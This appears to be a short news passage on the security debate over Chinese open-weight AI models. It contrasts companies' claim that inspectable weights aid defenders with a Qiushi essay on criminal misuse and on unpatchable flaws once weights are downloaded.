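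Chinese AI companies make one safety argument that suits their business. They have promoted open-weight models partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence, The Straits Times reports. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have all released such models. The Qiushi essay, however, says that criminals have used open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and that in 2026 a single flaw in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. A company can fix a model that runs on its own servers, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can't make them install the fix or stop using the old version.
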